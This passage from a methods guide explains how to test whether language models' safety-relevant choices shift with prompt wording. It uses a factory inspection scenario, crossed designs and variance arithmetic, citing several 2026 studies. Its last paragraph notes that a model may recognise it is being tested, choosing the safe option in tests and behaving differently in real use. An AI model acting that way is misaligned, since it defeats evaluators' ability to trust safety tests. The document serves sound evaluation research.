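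Researchers commit what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy when they treat a sample as if it were the whole population. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of a similar mistake, treating a single answer as typical of everything a model might write in response to a prompt.

The next step is to sort every planned change into one of the four kinds: restatement, loaded wording, changed instruction or changed question. Only restatements belong in the estimate of sensitivity to wording.

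Even a restatement can distort the results if it breaks the answer format. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested four wordings of the instructions for a multiple-choice knowledge test. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded this version because wordings are comparable only if they keep the same task, content and answer format.

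### Checking that restatements are equivalent

At least two reviewers, working separately, should check each restatement before it goes to the model. They should judge whether both versions contain the same facts, goal and question, and write down what each version implies. For the factory, they could check whether either wording suggests that a rule requires the second inspection.

For *AfriSyCo*, a study of how readily models defer to users, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) had native speakers of six African languages review 36 prompt templates. Each template received two separate reviews, which agreed on whether to accept or revise it in 29 cases. Some disagreements were about grammar, and others were about how certain a phrase sounded or whether it implied that an answer was already wrong. Such differences in wording could change a model's choice, so the researchers resolved the disagreements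 before running the test.

A language model can write the candidate wordings if people decide which ones to keep. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts in law, medicine and finance accepted or rejected each version the model wrote.

Models are less reliable as the only reviewers. Priest's *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studied how three AI systems choose remedies for complaints against financial companies. Two language models were told to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, such as that of an older, college-educated writer, while keeping every fact. Two other models then looked for factual changes that could affect the remedy. They caught 98% and 99% of the changes that Priest had made deliberately. But one flagged 3.3% of the ordinary rewrites and the other 11.7%, and only 1.8% were flagged by both. The reviewing models could detect large changes, but they often disagreed about subtle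 ones, which are the main risk in a restatement.

### Crossing the changes

In a crossed design, every scenario appears in every combination of wording, option order, persona and language. Changing one factor at a time takes fewer runs, but it misses cases where the effect of one factor depends on another.

*AfriSyCo*, for example, followed a model's correct answer to a factual question with a message that named a wrong answer, either as a candidate or as the correct answer. Some messages also asked the model to verify the question independently. The table shows how often seven open-weight models then chose the wrong answer.

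| How the message described the wrong answer | No request to verify (%) | Request to verify (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As a candidate | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| As correct | 74.7 | 67.0 |

Calling the wrong answer correct raised the rate by about 21 percentage points without the request and about 40 with it. Adding the request to every prompt as a seemingly harmless precaution would therefore have nearly doubled the reported effect.

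Testing every combination of factors quickly becomes expensive, so Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which factors matter. In one of his tests, language models judged whether other models' answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while the main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%, so extra wordings would have been a poor use of money in that test.

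Persona and language also need separate results. A persona changes the instruction, and a language can imply a different country, so averaging over them would mix several questions. (Translated prompts also need the checks described in "The language of the prompt".)

### Controls and stakes

A test of safety needs controls in which nobody's safety is at risk, like the furniture scenarios in ManagerBench. In the factory example, the second inspection could check only whether the labels are straight. A model that insists on keeping that inspection too is probably just cautious in general.

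The test also needs controls that change the facts enough that the model should change its answer. Otherwise, a model that ignores the prompt and always gives the same answer will look robust. Priest used two such edits, one adding a documented error by the bank and the other making the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference in results between these edits was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest effect of writing style, depending on the system. The small effects of style therefore aren't explained by systems ignoring the complaints.

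Varying the stakes is useful because a wording effect may be visible only when the decision is close. If a model always keeps an inspection when skipping it would save $200,000, the researcher should raise the saving until the model's choices start to change, and compare the wordings at that amount.

### Why more runs are not enough

Suppose a model's choice rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of *s* points, and the researcher tests *k* independent wordings. The wording part of the standard error of the average rate is

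*s* / √*k*,

however many times the researcher runs each prompt. If *s* is 8 points, one wording leaves a standard error of 8 points, four leave 4, and sixteen leave 2.

At a choice rate near 50%, 1,000 runs of one wording have a sampling error of 1.6 points. If the choice rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points, the total error is √(8² + 1.6²), or about 8.2 points, so reporting only the sampling error would understate the uncertainty by a factor of five. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over sixteen wordings would reduce the total error to about 2.5 points.

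The researcher has to estimate *s* from the data, and sampling noise inflates the raw estimate. With 30 runs per wording and a choice rate near 50%, noise alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the observed standard deviation is 12 points, the corrected estimate of *s* is √(12² − 9²), or about 8 points.

Messing simulated what happens when researchers ignore this kind of error. Language models judged pairs of chatbot answers, and the target was the average over five wordings and three judges. With 2,000 pairs, the usual 95% confidence intervals from a single wording and judge contained the target only 78% of the time. Coverage had been better with 100 pairs, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the target. (Some of this error came from the choice of judge, not the wording.)

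### Three wordings of one suggestion

Awuni and colleagues phrased the wrong suggestion in three ways. The table shows how much more often the models chose the wrong answer, X, when the message presented it as correct.

| Presented as a candidate | Presented as correct | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate answer: X." | "Correct answer: X." | 42.5 |
| "A possible answer is X." | "The correct answer is X." | 28.5 |
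| "Consider X as the candidate answer." | "Treat X as the correct answer." | 20.1 |

The average increase is 30.4 points. The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval of 28.4 to 32.3 by repeatedly resampling the 100 underlying questions. This interval applies only to these three pairs of wordings. When they resampled the wordings as well, the interval widened to between 20.7 and 42.0.

Even the wider interval is probably too narrow for a claim about wordings in general, and Awuni and colleagues warn against using it that way. Resampling three wordings can't show how a fourth would behave. The three increases have a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so the standard error, *s*/√*k*, is 6.5. But three wordings give a poor estimate of *s*. The usual correction, based on Student's *t* distribution, multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval from about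 2 to 58 points. On this calculation, presenting an answer as correct probably makes models choose it more often, but the size of the average effect is very uncertain.

The three pairs may not mean the same thing either. "Treat X as the correct answer" is an instruction, while the other two versions are statements, so some of the spread could come from that difference.

An unusual wording can also change the results far more than these three do. In a separate test in Twi, a language of Ghana, a paraphrase reduced Qwen3-8B's error rate from 70.8% to 4.2% over 48 cases.

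### When wordings move scenarios in opposite directions

A mixed-effects model estimates several sources of variation together. For scenario *i* and wording *j*, a simple version is

log-odds of the efficient choice = *μ* + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *cᵢⱼ* + order effect.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *aᵢ* is how far scenario *i* differs from it, and *bⱼ* is how much wording *j* shifts every scenario. The interaction, *cᵢⱼ*, is any extra shift that wording *j* causes in scenario *i* alone.

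The terms *a*, *b* and *c* are random effects. The model treats the scenarios and wordings as samples from larger populations, and estimates how widely each kind of effect varies. Option order is a fixed effect, because the test includes both possible orders. If the test includes personas or languages, they are usually fixed effects too, because the researcher chose them deliberately.

The interaction matters because opposite shifts can cancel out. Suppose a model recommends dropping a safety check at these rates:

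| Scenario | Wording 1 (%) | Wording 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 70 | 40 |
| Laboratory | 40 | 70 |
| Average | 55 | 55 |

An analysis without the interaction term *cᵢⱼ* would show no effect of wording and treat the 30-point changes as noise. The main analysis in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) includes effects of language and prompt but no interactions, and the paper cautions that the remaining variation is not "pure repeat noise". Separating an interaction from noise requires several answers for each combination of scenario and wording.

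The interaction between wording and scenario matters most to someone with a single decision to make. Suppose, working in points for simplicity, that the shifts shared by all scenarios have a standard deviation of 8 and the shifts specific to each scenario have a standard deviation of 15. With one wording, the average over many scenarios has an error of about 8 points, because the scenario-specific shifts mostly cancel out. The rate for the factory scenario alone has an error of √(8² + 15²), or 17 points.

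### Setting a limit and reporting the spread

The researcher should decide how large a shift will count as instability before seeing any results. Statistical significance can't set this threshold, because even a trivial shift can be significant in a very large test, while a small test can miss a serious one. A better threshold is based on something outside the test. For example, Khan and colleagues compared format effects with the differences between countries, and a company could use the number of extra unsafe decisions it would tolerate.

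A model should be called robust only if the whole confidence interval for the measured shift falls within the limit. If the limit is 5 points and the standard error is 2, the interval extends about 4 points in each direction, so the measured shift can be at most about 1 point. Priest chose limits for the size of group differences only after seeing the main results, and therefore uses the limits to describe the differences, not to test whether they matter.

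For a pair of opposite wordings, Lim and colleagues define framing disparity as

FD = *B*(*P*⁺) − *B*(*P*⁻),

where *B* is the model's average bias score, *P*⁺ is the set of positively worded prompts and *P*⁻ is the negatively worded set. The same calculation works for a choice rate. Suppose a model drops the inspection in 65% of runs when the prompt states that 98% of products will be sound without it, and in 45% when the prompt states that 2% will be faulty. The framing disparity is +20 points. The sign shows which wording gives the higher score, and the absolute value shows the size of the gap.

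A mean bias score can hide the effect of wording, so it needs the framing disparity beside it, which is the score with positive wording minus the score with negative wording. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 is unbiased. The mean is only 7.4, but the framing disparity is −41.4.

With three or more wordings, Lim and colleagues use the largest difference between any two, which tends to grow with the number of wordings. If the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (*s*) of 8 points, the expected largest difference is about 14 points for three wordings and 28 for sixteen. The standard deviation is therefore better for comparing studies with different numbers of wordings.

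Framing disparity also compares averages, so it would be zero for the factory and laboratory in the table above. A report should therefore include how often individual decisions change. In Priest's main test, the average rate at which the systems awarded money differed by less than 0.5 points between groups of writing styles. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases, depending on the system. Some of this was probably noise, since GPT-4o-mini changed 2.8% of its choices of remedy when given identical texts again.

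A stricter measure counts a case as a success only if the model answers every version correctly. On Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, nine models had average accuracies of 52% to 61%, but none got every version of any case right. This measure depends heavily on the number of versions, and each case had more than 50. With 54 versions, a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right in only about 6% of cases. For trade-offs, which often have no right answer, the share of scenarios in which the majority choice changes is easier to interpret, provided the report states how many wordings it used.

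### A full test of "cutting corners"

The factory example needs a design that separates the model's response to the phrase's tone from its guess about missing facts. Each prompt calls the plan "cost savings", "cutting corners" or simply "the change". The third name is needed because "cost savings" isn't neutral either.

Half of the prompts give no information about standards. For every name, the other half state that no law, industry standard or company policy requires the second inspection. They also state that each year this inspection catches 40 products with a sharp edge that could cause a small cut.

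| Part of the prompt | Versions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The factory and 39 similar decisions | 40 |
| Restatement of the other text | Four each from four writers | 16 |
| Name of the plan | "Cost savings", "cutting corners", "the change" | 3 |
| Facts about standards and harm | Omitted or stated | 2 |
| Option order | Each option first | 2 |
| Yearly saving | $20,000, $80,000, $200,000, $800,000 | 4 |

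This makes 30,720 prompts, fewer than half of the 72,000 rewritten complaints in Priest's main test. One run of each prompt is enough to start with, because each pair of scenario and restatement gets 48 answers. Rerunning a tenth of the prompts would measure how much answers vary between runs. Smaller experiments on ten of the scenarios could add personas and languages. They could also add controls in which the inspection checks only the labels, and versions in which it catches 400 dangerous products instead of 40.

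The main result is the gap between "cost savings" and "cutting corners". Every restatement appears with both names, so if a restatement raises the model's chance of dropping the inspection equally under both, the gap doesn't change. Restatements add error only when the gap varies between them. If the standard deviation of the gap is 8 points, using sixteen independent restatements gives a standard error of 2 points from this source.

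| Why the phrase matters | Gap with the facts omitted | Gap with the facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers missing facts | Large | Near zero |
| The model responds to the tone | Large | About the same |
| Both | Large | Smaller, but above zero |

These predictions are safer to test in log-odds than in percentage points. Suppose that when the facts are missing from the prompt, the model drops the inspection in 75% of runs for "cost savings" and 45% for "cutting corners". When the prompt states the facts, the rates are 95% and 84%. The gap stays at 1.3 in log-odds but falls from 30 points to 11, because stating the facts made the model more willing to drop the inspection under both names, and rates near 100% leave less room for a difference in points. The fall in points could therefore be mistaken for strong evidence that the model had been inferring missing facts. Raising and lowering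 the saving helps here too, since it allows a comparison at rates closer to 50%.

Testing four savings amounts also lets you express the effect of the wording in dollars. Suppose the model is equally likely to accept or reject the plan at $90,000 a year when it is called "cost savings", and at $240,000 a year when it is called "cutting corners". Switching to "cutting corners" then has the same effect as reducing the savings by $150,000 a year.

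If a gap remains when the prompt states the facts, it could still come from inference. A reader might think that the writer of "cutting corners" knows of a problem the prompt leaves out, or might not believe that no standard applies. To check, the researcher can show the same prompts in separate conversations and ask how likely it is that a rule requires the inspection and how many people the inspection protects. If the estimates are the same for both names but the choices differ, tone becomes the more likely explanation. Another version could tell the model that the name was picked at random, so that the name carries no information about the factory.

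### What a careful check can miss

An average over sixteen wordings can hide a dependence on context. Suppose a model keeps the inspection whenever the prompt reads like an engineer's note and drops it whenever the prompt reads like a budget memo. If half the wordings are of each type, the model keeps the inspection 50% of the time on average, which doesn't describe its behavior in either context. A mixed-effects model would show a large spread between wordings but wouldn't explain it. The researcher has to look at the individual wordings, and may then need to report two trade-offs instead of one.

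The formula *s*/√*k* also assumes that the wordings are independent, but paraphrases by the same model may be too alike. Priest broke down the variation between versions of the same complaint for one of the three systems and found that about 47% of it came from which of the two models had written the version. If half of the wording variance for a given scenario came from the writer and *s* were 8 points, sixteen paraphrases by one writer would leave an error of about 5.8 points, not the 2 that the formula gives. Four paraphrases from each of four writers would leave about 3.2. It is therefore better to use several models as well as people than to ask one model for more versions.

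Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it suspected this in ManagerBench, and a model could also suspect a test without saying so. Running each prompt in a new conversation prevents the model from seeing all sixteen versions of the factory scenario together, but a single prompt may still look artificial. The factory design could make this worse, because real managers rarely say both that no standard applies and that they are cutting corners. Adding more wordings won't solve the problem, because a model could choose the safe option under all of them and behave differently in real use. Placing the decision in an ordinary task, such as reviewing a long budget report, would make the test harder to recognise, although the longer document could itself affect the choice.
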